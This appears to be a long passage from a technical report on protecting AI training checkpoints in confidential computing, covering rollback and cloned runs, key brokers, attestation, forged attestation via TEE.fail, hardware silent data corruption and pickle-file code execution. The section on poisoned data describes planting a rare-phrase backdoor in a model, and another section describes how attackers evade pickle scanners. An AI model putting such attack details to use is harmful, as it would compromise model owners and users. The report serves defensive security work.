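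Briongos and colleagues classified none of the seven machine-learning systems in their study as vulnerable to cloning, but this is only mildly reassuring for training. They judged each system from its design documents and counted only attacks that meaningfully exploit its state, which excluded interruptions of service. Most of the machine-learning systems also had no stored state to roll back, unlike a training job that saves its progress every half hour.

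Briongos and colleagues had earlier built CloneBuster, which detects copies on the same processor by watching for competition over the processor's cache. In tests, it achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of missed clones and false alarms) of up to 0.99. But it can't detect a copy on another machine, and a confidential virtual machine can start anywhere if its key comes from a remote service.

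### Two runs from one checkpoint

Suppose the attacker starts the running example twice from checkpoint 42, on two sets of eight virtual machines. Run A and run B have the same weights, data position and random-number state, so at first they do almost the same work. The owner then sends an instruction to stop using a certain data set, and the attacker delivers it only to run A. With a plain counter, events could continue like this:

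| Event | Run A | Run B | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both runs start | Loads 42 | Loads 42 | 42 |
| The instruction arrives | Drops the data set | Keeps using it | 42 |
| Run A saves | Writes 43 | Continues training | 43 |
| Run B saves | Continues training | Writes 44 | 44 |
| The attacker crashes both and restarts the job | Its checkpoint is rejected | Its checkpoint loads | 44 |

The owner received confirmation of the instruction from run A, but the job now continues from run B, which never received the instruction. The freshness check accepted the wrong branch because run B made the last update.

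Two runs can also repeat each other's nonces, as a restarted job can repeat its own, unless each save uses a new random key.

The trusted record can prevent the wrong branch from becoming the accepted one if each update specifies the state it replaces. Suppose run A sends the service a request to replace the hash of manifest 42 with the hash of its manifest 43, and the request succeeds. If run B then tries to replace the hash of manifest 42 as well, the service rejects the request because it now holds the hash of A's manifest 43, and it can warn the owner. The service must do the check and the replacement as a single operation. Otherwise, the two runs' checks and replacements could interleave, as in BI-SGX.

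Both runs can still be active for up to half an hour, and the attacker can choose which one saves first. If run B saves first, the service rejects run A's update and the instruction is lost. The owner should therefore treat an instruction as carried out only when the service has recorded a checkpoint that includes it.

Registering each run when it starts closes most of this gap. The new run creates a signing key pair inside its TEE and sends the public key to the service. The service gives the run a higher restart number and from then on accepts updates only from that run, so earlier runs can no longer commit anything. Registration also gives restart numbers the trustworthy source they need, because two runs can't receive the same number. In a related method by Sommer and colleagues, each boot creates a new key, the user has to approve the machine again, and the counter service rejects cloned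 or restored copies.

The eight virtual machines of one run should register as a group, or the attacker could combine four machines from each run. A replaced run may keep computing until it next contacts the service. If it can release results in the meantime, such as answers with noise added for privacy, it should have to check with the service before each release.

Sometimes the owner wants two runs from one checkpoint, for example to compare two learning rates. The second run should get a new job number and its own entry in the trusted record, including the hash of the manifest it started from. If the runs use privacy noise, they must share one privacy budget, because both publish results about the same people.

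## Releasing keys and restoring the job

A job can't resume from a checkpoint it can't decrypt, even if the checkpoint is fresh. The key has to remain available after the machine that wrote the checkpoint fails, because machine failure is one of the main reasons to restart. If each of the eight machines in the running example kept its key inside its own processor, one failed processor would make eight of the 64 shards unreadable, and the other 56 are little use without them. Letting the key move to a replacement machine avoids this problem, but the attacker here runs the data centre and chooses which machine the job gets, so the key could also move to a machine the attacker has set up to steal it.

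### Sealing and key brokers

The strictest kind of sealing ties the key to one chip and one program. The processor computes

k = KDF(chip secret, program measurement),

where KDF is a key derivation function like the one in Graphcore's design and the measurement is a hash of the program's code. The same program on the same chip gets the same key after every restart, so nobody has to store it. Any other chip or program gets a different key. A hardware failure therefore destroys the key, and a one-line bug fix puts it out of the new program's reach.

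Some platforms also recognise the developer who signed a program, according to *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management*, and a sealing key can depend on that identity instead of the exact code. The key then survives updates, because every version signed by the same developer gets the same key. This includes older versions with known security holes, and an attacker could run one to extract the key unless the processor also enforces a minimum version. The key is also still tied to the chip, so it is lost if the chip is lost.

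The same paper's migration system, TALOS, avoids the chip problem for planned moves. Each machine runs a small migration service inside a TEE, with its own certified key pair. A trusted orchestrator checks each service once, when the machine joins. After that, two machines can verify each other and transfer encrypted state without the orchestrator. This suits scheduled maintenance but doesn't help after a machine fails, because the failed machine can't send its state.

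GPUs don't provide a lasting key either, since their session keys are lost in a reset. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) recommends persistence mode, a setting that keeps the driver loaded and its keys intact when no program is using the GPU. This helps if the training program crashes but the virtual machine keeps running.

A key broker is a separate service that stores the key and releases it only to an environment whose attestation meets the owner's policy. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a blog post from Confidential AI, which sells such a system, explains that the basic reason to use a broker is that machines start and stop all the time, so they need to share a secret that outlasts any of them. Ordinary secrets services trust the control plane, the software that manages a Kubernetes cluster, to identify the program requesting a key. An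 attacker who runs the control plane could give any program any name, so the broker relies on hardware evidence instead.

| Method | If the chip fails | If the program changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed to the chip and exact program | Key lost | New version can't get the key |
| Sealed to the chip and the program's signer | Key lost | Every signed version gets the key |
| Key broker | Key survives | New version gets the key once the owner approves it |

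For a job on eight machines that has to survive the loss of any of them, only the broker works.

### How a broker releases a key

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of a reference architecture from June 2026, describes the process for containers, and NVIDIA gives nearly the same steps for plain virtual machines. Both versions are for companies that serve finished models, but a checkpoint key can take the same route. Before the job starts, the owner gives the broker the key, a release policy, and reference values, which are the measurements of approved software and firmware. When a virtual machine later asks for the key, the exchange goes roughly like this:

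1. The verifier sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before.
2. The virtual machine creates a temporary key pair, called a transport key, and keeps the private half in its private memory.
3. The CPU signs a report that contains the virtual machine's measurements, the challenge and a hash of the public transport key. The GPUs sign their own reports, which also include the challenge.
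4. The verifier follows the signatures back to the manufacturers' root certificates, checks for revoked certificates, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
5. The broker checks the result against the owner's policy.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the checkpoint key with the public transport key and sends it.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the key inside its private memory.

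NVIDIA specifies only a "secure channel" for delivery. The Weight Custody Manifest, a newer standard described below, uses a transport key.

The challenge stops an attacker from replaying an old report from a healthy machine. The hash in step 3 stops an attacker who forwards the challenge to a genuine virtual machine, collects its valid report, and attaches their own public key. The substituted key won't match the hash in the signed report.

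The broker needs evidence from both the CPUs and the GPUs, because a genuine GPU could be plugged into an ordinary server whose owner reads everything on the CPU side. According to Intel's documentation for its attestation service, a GPU's protection relies on the CPU's TEE to establish trust in the GPU and to manage the encrypted channel between them. A full restart of the running example therefore involves eight reports from virtual machines and 64 from GPUs.

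Verification also depends on outside services. Intel's software can check GPU reports locally, but it gets the reference data from NVIDIA's online service. If that data is missing or has expired, key release should fail, according to NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*. An outage at a chip maker could therefore prevent a job from restarting.

The owner also has to decide how many checkpoints one key release unlocks. If each checkpoint has its own random key, encrypted under a longer-lived key, it is safer for the broker to keep the longer-lived key and decrypt one checkpoint key per restart. Releasing the longer-lived key would open every checkpoint the job has saved. The job can still save without contacting the broker, by encrypting each new checkpoint key with the broker's public key. An attacker could use the same public key to create a checkpoint, but the trusted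 record that lists the latest manifest would not contain it.

### What the attestation has to cover

An attestation report usually covers only what was in the virtual machine at launch. In Confidential AI's version of Kubernetes, one virtual machine forms a whole node and starts containers later, so two unrelated containers on the same node have identical attestations. With launch measurements alone, any container on an approved node could have fetched any other container's secrets, so Confidential AI had to add a separate identity for each workload, covering the container image and its arguments.

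A training program's launch arguments matter because many programs have options that would defeat the encryption, such as writing an unencrypted copy of the weights for debugging. If the attestation covers only the code, an attacker can start the approved program with that option switched on. NVIDIA's design avoids the shared-node problem by putting each pod (a group of containers that run together) in its own virtual machine. Its acceptance tests include checks that a pod with altered launch parameters does not get the key, and that attempts to open a debugging session or dump memory fail.

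### The Weight Custody Manifest and other current systems

OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes it as an open standard that lets a model's builder decide where others can decrypt its weights. (Elsewhere in this report, "manifest" means a list of shards.) The virtual machine asks a broker for a single-use challenge, and the attestation binds the challenge, the transport key and a measurement of the running program. The builder can withdraw access later if conditions change.

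OPAQUE reports that it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud, but its public demo and tests don't confirm this. The quick-start demo runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 test cases, in four levels, use artificial certificate roots and skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. Passing them shows that the code follows the protocol's rules, so code that wrongly accepts an expired challenge would presumably fail. The tests don't check whether the code can distinguish a real H100 from a fake one, so a builder has to test that on the machine that will run the model.

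The standard could probably work for checkpoints too, with the job's owner as the builder. But OPAQUE designed it for finished weights that rarely change, whereas a training job produces a new file and key every half hour.

NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* includes another broker, based on Red Hat's build of the open-source Trustee, although Red Hat still labels its support for confidential GPUs a technology preview. NVIDIA also lists a version from Fortanix, validated on RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs with AMD processors. NVFlare, NVIDIA's framework for training across several organisations, is closer to what a training job needs. NVIDIA says that NVFlare's confidential virtual machines have encrypted disk partitions, and that a broker holds the keys until attestation succeeds.

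CoreWeave announced in October 2026 that customers can keep the keys for their stored data in their own systems, for training as well as inference. This doesn't by itself keep plaintext away from CoreWeave, because the key has to leave the customer's systems to be used. CoreWeave offers attestation, which a customer's key system can require before releasing a key. It doesn't yet protect data in use on its GPUs, but plans to, starting with selected bare-metal machines.

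### Updating the software during a run

If the owner fixes a bug in the training program in the second week of a run, the new program will have a different measurement, so the broker won't give it the key. This is correct because the broker can't distinguish a bug fix from an attacker's modified copy.

NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* says to record the new measurements, approve the policy change, and keep the old values in case the update has to be reversed. For a training job, the order is important:

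1. The owner builds and signs the new version and computes its measurement.
2. The owner adds this measurement to the broker's policy while the old version is still training.
3. The old version saves a checkpoint and stops.
4. The new version attests, gets the key and resumes.
5. Once the new version has trained and saved successfully, the owner removes the old measurement.

Updating the program doesn't require re-encrypting the checkpoint, because the key doesn't depend on the program's measurement. If the checkpoint were sealed to the exact program, the old version would have to transfer its data to the new one before shutting down, which it couldn't do after a crash.

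Step 5 is easy to forget. If the update fixed a security flaw, an attacker can start the flawed version and request the key for as long as the old measurement is approved. In that case it is better to remove the old measurement before the new version starts, even though a failed update will then stop the job until somebody repairs it.

The hosting company can also cause a mismatch by updating firmware or a driver. Some updates are urgent. Google Cloud, for example, reported in April 2026 that it had dealt with a vulnerability in its SEV-SNP virtual machines. When an update is urgent, the owner should raise the minimum firmware version in the policy, and a replacement machine with old firmware will then fail attestation. The owner needs advance notice of planned updates, or a routine restart could be delayed while somebody reviews new measurements.

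### Withdrawing access

The owner can withdraw access by disabling the key at the broker. NVIDIA's test for this requires decryption to fail at startup, so that the service doesn't run using access that has been withdrawn. Its change-control rules also require a record of who disabled the key, why they did so, what the change affected, and who can approve recovery.

Withdrawing permission blocks only future requests for the key. A virtual machine that already has the key in memory can keep using it until the machine stops, unless its software checks with the broker regularly. A job that contacts a trusted record every half hour could check its permission at the same time, and stop if permission has been withdrawn.

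Changing the longer-lived key doesn't protect old checkpoints if an attacker has already stolen it. The owner could decrypt the small checkpoint keys and encrypt them under a new key in a few seconds, without touching the 782 GB of data, which is fine for routine key changes. But an attacker who stole the old key and copied the encrypted checkpoint keys and files can still read those checkpoints. After a theft, the owner should assume that the old checkpoints are readable and protect only the later ones.

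### When several owners must agree

A training run may combine one company's model with data from two hospitals, each of which wants to approve every use of the result. Graphcore's design handles this by deriving the key from a secret that each party supplies. With brokers, the parties can split the key. Each has a random share the same length as the key, and

k = k₁ ⊕ k₂ ⊕ k₃.

Anyone with only two shares learns nothing about k, because every possible k fits some value of the missing share. Each party's broker checks the attestation against that party's own policy before releasing its share, and the virtual machine combines the three shares in private memory. The shares should be created inside the TEE at the first start, so that no party sees the whole key.

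NVFlare applies a similar rule to machines. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing*, participants work on a job together only if they trust one another's attestation, and either all of them use confidential computing or none do.

Unanimous consent has practical drawbacks. All three parties have to approve every software update, and a restart needs all three brokers. If each broker is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all three are up about 99.7% of the time, so the expected downtime rises from about nine hours a year to 26. If one party loses its share, nobody can read the checkpoints again. Requiring only two of the three shares would prevent this, but it would also let two parties overrule the third. When consent must be unanimous, each party should keep a backup of its own share instead.

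### When the broker fails

A short broker outage blocks restarts but doesn't interrupt training, because the running machines already have what they need in memory. NVIDIA's tests require the workload to fail with a clear error when the broker or its key store is down, rather than fall back on a stored key. That is the right choice for secrecy, but it gives an attacker another way to stop the job.

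Permanently losing the broker is much worse. If it held the only copy of the longer-lived key, every checkpoint becomes useless, even though the files are intact. The owner needs at least one backup of the key, either offline or in a hardware security module (a device built to store keys). NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* treats a redundant broker and an external key store as outside the release's scope and leaves both to the operator, so someone who installs only the default configuration could easily end up with a single point of failure.

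The broker can run inside the same cluster, with a TEE protecting its memory, as in Confidential AI's design. This is convenient, but the broker also has stored state, including the policy. An attacker who rolls that state back could restore a measurement that the owner removed, so the broker needs the same freshness protection as a checkpoint. For a single job, it is simpler to run the broker on the small server at the owner's premises that already keeps the trusted record of checkpoints.

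### Restoring the running example

Suppose the machine with GPUs 16 to 23 fails at 14:31, while the job is writing checkpoint 43. Checkpoint 42, from 14:00, is the latest one in the trusted record, and its restart number is 3. The sequence below is a proposal that combines the mechanisms described so far. TALOS is the closest published system. It verifies both the program and its restored state before execution resumes, but it moves single applications, not groups of GPUs.

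1. Replace the machine. The other seven machines stop, because each training step needs all 64 GPUs. The hosting company provides a new machine with all eight GPUs in confidential mode and starts the owner's approved image on it.
2. Attest. The new virtual machine sends its evidence to the verifier. The seven survivors attest again too, in case the policy has changed since they started. All eight then open encrypted connections and check one another's attestation.
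3. Release the key. The broker looks up the current checkpoint in the trusted record and releases only its key, along with its number and manifest hash.
4. Choose the checkpoint. The job searches storage for the manifest with that hash. It ignores file names and dates, so the unfinished files of checkpoint 43 can't confuse it.
5. Verify the manifest and indexes. Each virtual machine checks the manifest's tag, hash, job number and restart number, and all eight compare their results. Each GPU's loader then checks its shard index against the manifest.
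6. Load the shards. The loader verifies and decrypts each chunk in private memory before copying it to the GPU. The new machine reads shards 16 to 23, and the survivors reload their own, because the state in their memory is from a later step.
7. Restore the small state. The job sets the step count, learning-rate schedule, data position and random-number generators to the values in the manifest.
8. Raise the restart number. The group registers its new signing key with the trusted record, which changes the restart number from 3 to 4. Training then begins.

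The seven surviving machines have to go back to the 14:00 checkpoint when the new machine joins. They still have their own state from 14:31, but there is no copy of the failed machine's eighth from that time.

If even one of 200,000 chunks fails its check in step 6, no GPU should start training. The loader can fetch another copy of the chunk, since a damaged disk is more likely than an attack, but it must never skip the chunk or replace it with zeros.

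Step 7 can restore the wrong data position because data loaders read ahead. At 14:00 they may have fetched several thousand documents that the model had not yet trained on. If the manifest records the last document fetched, the resumed job skips those documents. The manifest should instead record the last document the model trained on, and the restarted loaders should begin with empty queues. The generators that create encryption keys must not return to their old state.

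Raising the restart number last protects against a race. If the attacker only paused the "dead" machine, they could wake the old group during step 6, in time for it to commit checkpoint 43. The registration request should therefore include the hash of the manifest that the new group loaded. If the trusted record now contains a different hash, the record rejects the request and the new group returns to step 3. If the request succeeds before the old group commits, the old group can no longer commit anything. A restore that fails halfway also leaves the record unchanged, so the job can safely retry.

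Replacing the machine doesn't weaken any of these checks. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* says that an operator can relaunch or replace a virtual machine in an emergency, but that doing so doesn't grant access to unencrypted keys. If the emergency fix changes a measured component, key release stops until somebody reviews and registers the new measurement. The owner can reduce the risk of a long wait by testing spare machines beforehand with a harmless sample key. NVIDIA also includes this test in its acceptance tests.

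### Committing 64 shards together

In step 4, the job ignored checkpoint 43 because it had never been committed. All 64 shards become valid together when the job updates the trusted record.

Each writer should report to the coordinator only after storage has confirmed that its shard is on permanent media and not just in a cache. If any writer fails to report in time, the coordinator abandons the save. Otherwise it writes the manifest and then updates the record. The result of a crash depends on how far the save has got:

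| When the job crashes | What is on storage | What loads next |
|---|---|---|
| While writing the shards | Part of checkpoint 43 | 42 |
| After the last shard, before the manifest | All 64 shards, no manifest | 42 |
| After the manifest, before the record changes | All of checkpoint 43 | 42 |
| After the record changes | All of checkpoint 43 | 43 |

The rule in the third row discards a usable checkpoint, but accepting a manifest one step ahead of the record would let the attacker choose between 42 and 43. Occasionally losing half an hour of training is acceptable because the gap lasts only a fraction of a second.

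The connection may also fail after the coordinator sends the update but before it gets a reply. The coordinator then reads the record's current hash. If it is checkpoint 43's hash, the update succeeded. If it is still checkpoint 42's, the coordinator sends the request again, which is safe because the request only works while the record contains 42's hash. The job can delete checkpoint 42 only after the coordinator confirms that the record contains 43's hash.

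### Surviving deletion

Atomic commit can't prevent storage from confirming a write and later discarding the data, which leaves the trusted record pointing to a checkpoint that no longer exists. Reading the shards back proves only that they existed when they were read. The only remedy is another copy that the same attacker can't reach.

Copies of a shard in the memory of the other seven virtual machines protect against an ordinary failure, but not against somebody who can turn off the whole building.

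Each checkpoint in the running example is 840 billion bytes, so sending one to a second company every half hour would take about 3.7 gigabits per second on average. Copying one in four reduces this to just under 1 gigabit per second, but puts up to about two hours of training at risk, plus the time the copy takes. If the job commits each checkpoint before copying it, the owner may have to let the job return to the last copied one, because the trusted record will list a later checkpoint that the attacker has deleted.

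Instead of storing full copies, the owner can use an erasure code, which can turn four pieces of data into six, any four of which are enough to rebuild the original. If each piece is stored with a different company, the checkpoint survives the loss of any two. This takes 1.5 times the storage of the original, compared with three times for three full copies, which also survive two losses. But the owner has to deal with six storage companies, so for one job a single full copy elsewhere is probably more practical.

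A backup copy of the checkpoint has to include the manifest, the shard indexes and the encrypted checkpoint key, because a second set of shards is useless if an attacker can delete the only file that contains their key. The broker's key and the trusted record need their own backups.

### Why the training program saves its own state

All of this would be simpler if the system could save the state of a running virtual machine, including its GPUs, and resume it elsewhere. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing CUDA Applications with CRIU* describes a tool that does roughly this for a single process outside confidential mode, much as CRIUgpu does for containers. The version it describes needed driver 550 or later and couldn't move a process to a different GPU.

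In confidential mode, the same tool returns the error "operation not supported". A user reported this in an undated thread on NVIDIA's forum, *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*, and NVIDIA replied that it would treat the question as a feature request. NVIDIA also confirmed that live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another host, was unsupported. The stated concern was that a malicious infrastructure owner could migrate the customer's data to their own machine. NVIDIA said it was investigating the feature.

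This doesn't appear to have changed for GPUs. NVIDIA's operations guide from late 2025 has a list of unsupported features, and it doesn't mention checkpointing. Google Cloud made live migration generally available for some confidential virtual machines in April 2026, but only on its C3D machines, which have no GPUs, and only with AMD SEV, which predates SEV-SNP.

Two technical problems help explain the delay. A saved driver would contain session keys that the GPU destroys when it resets, so the restored driver would have to negotiate new ones without disrupting the program. Attestation is harder. A launch measurement covers what the virtual machine contained when it started, but a restored snapshot replaces most of that memory. The attestation report would still describe the approved image while the machine ran whatever was in the snapshot. TALOS addresses this for small programs by checking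 the restored state separately and comparing the program's system calls with an expected pattern.

Checkpoints made by the training program avoid both problems. The new virtual machine starts from an approved image, sets up its own GPU sessions, and then loads only named tensors and a few settings. The files don't contain passwords or session keys, and a newer version of the program can load them, possibly on a different number of GPUs. However, the programmer must remember to save everything that matters, and forgetting the state of a random-number generator doesn't cause an error.

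### Forged attestation

Key release assumes that only a genuine TEE can sign an attestation report. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that someone with physical access to a server can break this assumption. Their attack, *TEE.fail*, uses a device on the memory bus to watch encrypted traffic between the processor and DDR5 memory. Intel and AMD encrypt that memory with AES-XTS, and the attack exploits the mode's repeated ciphertexts, according to SC Media. The equipment is cheap and available in shops.

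The TEE.fail researchers extracted secret keys from TDX and SEV-SNP machines, in some cases including attestation keys. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying that some of the keys came from "fully updated machines in trusted status", so requiring the latest firmware would not have helped. They also used the keys to defeat NVIDIA's GPU attestation and run AI workloads without any TEE protection. Two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post, states that the TEE.fail researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements and that Intel's verification still gave it the highest trust level.

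SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD replied that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat models. Neither company plans a fix. According to the forum post, Intel can't repair the memory encryption through microcode, and AMD plans no firmware updates.

The consequences are worse for stored checkpoints than for data in memory. An attacker who taps a memory bus during training has to extract the weights from live traffic. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can forge a report of a virtual machine that passes the broker's checks, send it at any time, and receive the checkpoint key in plaintext on an ordinary computer. This could unlock every stored checkpoint whose key the broker still releases, including those from jobs that finished long ago. If the policy accepts any genuine chip, the stolen key doesn't have to come from a machine that worked on the job.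 Help Net Security notes that the Weight Custody Manifest has the same limit, because a valid signature can't prove that the signing key is still inside the hardware.

The attacker could use a forged report to alter the model as well as read it. They could register as a new run, load the latest checkpoint, change the weights and commit the result. The trusted record would accept the altered checkpoint as the current one, and every tag in it would be valid.

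Owners can limit the damage in three ways. The policy can list the individual chips rented for the job, so that a key stolen from any other server is useless. It can also require a person to approve each restart, which is practical for a job that restarts every few days, though an attacker can crash a machine first to make the request look normal. Deleting old keys is probably the most useful measure. A job that saves 48 times a day for 30 days produces 1,440 checkpoints, and destroying a checkpoint's key and all backups of that key makes every copy of the checkpoint permanently unreadable. But the broker always has to release the key to the latest checkpoint, which usually has the most valuable weights. To protect that checkpoint, the owner depends on locks, cameras and the honesty of the people who can open the server.

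## Valid checkpoints with bad contents

A faulty GPU can accidentally produce a bad checkpoint with valid tags, even if nobody has forged an attestation. If the GPU miscalculates an update, the job encrypts the wrong weights, computes valid tags for them and commits the result as the latest checkpoint.

Training repeats one calculation,

s_{t+1} = F(s_t, d_t),

where s_t is the job's full state after step t, d_t is the next batch of data, and F is the training step the owner intended. Authentication shows that the state a job loads is the state an earlier run saved. It doesn't show that the earlier run applied F correctly at every step, or that it used the data the owner chose. The hardware may have computed something else, somebody may have tampered with the data, or the program may not do what the owner thinks it does. Some checkpoint files can even change the program, because loading them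 runs code.

### Hardware errors that raise no alarm

Silent data corruption is a wrong result from hardware that reports no error. Error-correcting memory catches most flipped bits in stored data, but it doesn't check arithmetic.

The most detailed measurements come from ByteDance. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes running a detector called AEGIS on the company's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure, such as the loss becoming NaN (not a number).

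That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. *Gemini* (2023) gives a similar estimate for Google's own chips, one every week or two. The running example's 30-day run uses only 46,000 GPU-hours, so its chance of an incident is about 2.4%. The risk is probably higher at a company that screens its machines less carefully than ByteDance does. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues at Google, 2025) reports that defective chips pass factory tests at least ten times as often as industry targets allow.

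Testing GPUs before a run can miss many defects. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. Some GPUs gave a wrong result every time they repeated the calculation that had exposed the fault, while others did so once in 100 million tries. Many failed only on certain operations or certain ranges of numbers.

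In one case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster, and the loss spiked in six of them, each time at a different step. The cause was a defective GPU. A software bug would normally cause a spike at the same step in every run.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared training on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with training on healthy machines. On 12 of the 15, the error in the gradients never exceeded 2% of the gradients' size, and the highest error on any machine was 5%. During pretraining, the loss stayed close to the healthy machine's, but the weights drifted towards a different solution. A different solution isn't necessarily worse, since changing the random seed also produces one. But fine-tuning on some of the machines produced loss spikes, a few of which ruined the weights completely.

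The most harmful errors may also be the hardest to notice. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) injected errors into different parts of small language models, with up to about a billion weights. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words a model attends to, barely affected the loss at the time but left the largest difference at the end of training. Errors in most other parts of the forward calculation caused bigger jumps in the loss that faded. The injected errors were far more frequent than real ones.

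### Poisoned data and compromised programs

An attacker who plants documents in the training data can put a backdoor in the model without breaking into the TEE. The job reads the documents and applies F correctly, and the model learns the backdoor. If the data's owner encrypted and tagged the documents after the attacker planted them, their tags are valid too. The training loss may look normal because the backdoor affects only how the model responds to a rare phrase.

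A compromised program is worse. Suppose an attacker alters a software library that the training program depends on, and the owner then builds the program, measures it and adds the measurement to the key broker's policy. Attestation then confirms that the altered program is running. That program has the checkpoint key, so it can write any weights with valid tags. It can also report false results for any check that runs inside it, including the loss.

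Checks against a compromised program therefore have to run outside it. A second team can build the program from reviewed source code and compare measurements before anyone approves it. This catches tampering in the first team's build system, but not a malicious change in the source code both teams used.

### Checkpoint files that run code

PyTorch, the most common training library, has long saved checkpoints with pickle, Python's standard way to store objects. *PickleBall* (2025) explains that a pickle file is a small program that runs when the file is loaded, and some of its instructions can import and call any Python function. This feature lets the file specify how to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can use it to run a command on the machine before the training program has loaded any weights.

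In a confidential virtual machine, an attacker's code in a checkpoint file runs after attestation, so the attestation report doesn't reveal it. The code then has access to the keys and weights in memory.

Authentication stops an attacker who controls only the storage, as long as the loader checks the tags before it unpickles anything. Malicious code can still get in if the job starts from a public model that somebody else saved as a pickle file. A compromised version of the training program may also hide code in its own checkpoint, which would carry a valid tag. If the owner then repairs the program and resumes from that checkpoint, the hidden code runs inside the repaired version.

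Scanners try to detect malicious pickle files before they are loaded. Most look for functions on a list of dangerous ones, so an attacker can evade them by using a function that isn't on the list or calling a listed one indirectly. *DITTO* (2026) reports that every scanner it tested failed to scan seven files that exploited unusual loading paths. It also describes two attacks that use pickle's extension registry, a table of short codes that stand for functions. At least one scanner read both attack files without an error but missed the malicious behaviour.

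A restricted loader is safer because it permits only a short list of functions instead of forbidding some. PyTorch has one, the weights-only unpickler, and *PickleBall* found no other available for models in 2025. A data-only format such as Safetensors is safest because it contains no code to run. It can't store arbitrary Python objects, so the job has to save its data position and other settings as plain text or numbers, for example in the manifest. A job that converts its weights to Safetensors but leaves the optimizer state in a pickle file still risks running malicious code when it loads that file.

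### Checks on the contents

No single check covers all the ways a checkpoint's contents can go wrong:

| Check | Hardware error | Poisoned data | Compromised program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest in GPU memory | Only if it happens after the digest | No | No |
| Loss and norm alarms | Sometimes, and often late | Rarely | No |
| Recomputation on other hardware | Usually | No | Only with an independent program |
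| Signature on the finished model | No | No | No |
| Hash chain over checkpoints | No, but shows which checkpoints came later | Same | Same |

Just after a weight update, each GPU computes a digest, which is a hash of its tensors while they are still in GPU memory. The job compares this digest with a hash of the data it is about to encrypt, which catches damage during the copy to the CPU. A digest can also catch the kind of damage that Lei and colleagues found in a GPU whose memory flipped one bit of a stored number without triggering error correction. The job can check the digest again after a restore puts the data back in GPU memory. The digest should be stored encrypted, because anyone who could read it could test guesses about the contents.

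If an error occurs before the GPU computes a digest, the digest can't catch it. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out a similar gap in comparing digests between GPUs with identical copies of the model. If one GPU computes a wrong gradient, the job averages it with the others and sends the same wrong average to every copy, so the copies still match. In the running example, each GPU holds a different slice of the saved state, so there is no second copy to compare.

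Alarms on the loss or the size (norm) of the gradients add almost no computation. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on real incidents, these alarms caught 25% of the defective GPUs. When the researchers injected errors instead, a loss alarm caught 16% of them, after an average of 127 steps. The running example takes about 18 seconds per step and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, so it would usually have committed at least one bad checkpoint before the alarm went off.

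Xia and colleagues found that a loss alarm did even worse against sparse errors on a model with a billion weights, making practically no difference to the final damage. Their method computes the queries and keys twice, watches for sudden changes in size elsewhere, and rescales the gradients. It removed nearly all of the damage and slowed training by 1.65% on one model and 6.76% on another. The detector compares each step with the previous 64, but an ordinary checkpoint doesn't include that history. After a restart, the detector reloads a sample from an earlier calibration, which may no longer fit a job that has been training for weeks. It would be better to save the history with the rest of the small state.

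AEGIS checks the arithmetic more directly. To test a matrix product C = AB, it multiplies both sides by a column of ones, written **1**, and compares

C**1** with A(B**1**).

Computing the right-hand side takes far less work than computing AB again. Rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even on a healthy GPU, so the check needs a threshold, and raising it to avoid false alarms means missing more small errors. AEGIS does the sums in 32-bit numbers, which caught 98% of injected errors at a size where 16-bit sums caught none. It then repeats suspicious calculations during idle moments and compares the results bit by bit. This slowed training on ByteDance's jobs by only 0.86%, partly because AEGIS checked only a sample of the matrix products. In a test on eight faulty machines, AEGIS detected all eight, while the vendor's diagnostic tools detected two.

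The most thorough option is to run every training calculation twice. In *SpareTrain*, Park, Kim and colleagues reduced the overhead to between 3% and 14% by using idle GPU time and calculations that training already repeats, though they tested it on at most 32 GPUs.

### Repeating a stretch of training

Recomputation loads an earlier checkpoint, repeats the steps that followed and compares the result with the later checkpoint the job saved. It catches errors that don't show up in the loss. The repeat should use different hardware, because a GPU that makes the same mistake every time would reproduce the error and the results would match.

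According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's system immediately replayed any step with suspicious measurements during training. It replayed 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays revealed real corruption, so about one step in 6,700 was corrupt. False alarms hardly mattered because each required repeating only one step. In Google's earlier large runs, finding a faulty machine could take many hours, and engineers then had to go back and repeat many steps. A job that works this way should finish any pending replay before it commits a checkpoint.

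Comparing bit by bit requires deterministic arithmetic, which GPUs don't provide by default. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in whatever order its threads finish, and a cluster may change the order in which it combines gradients when a network card fails.

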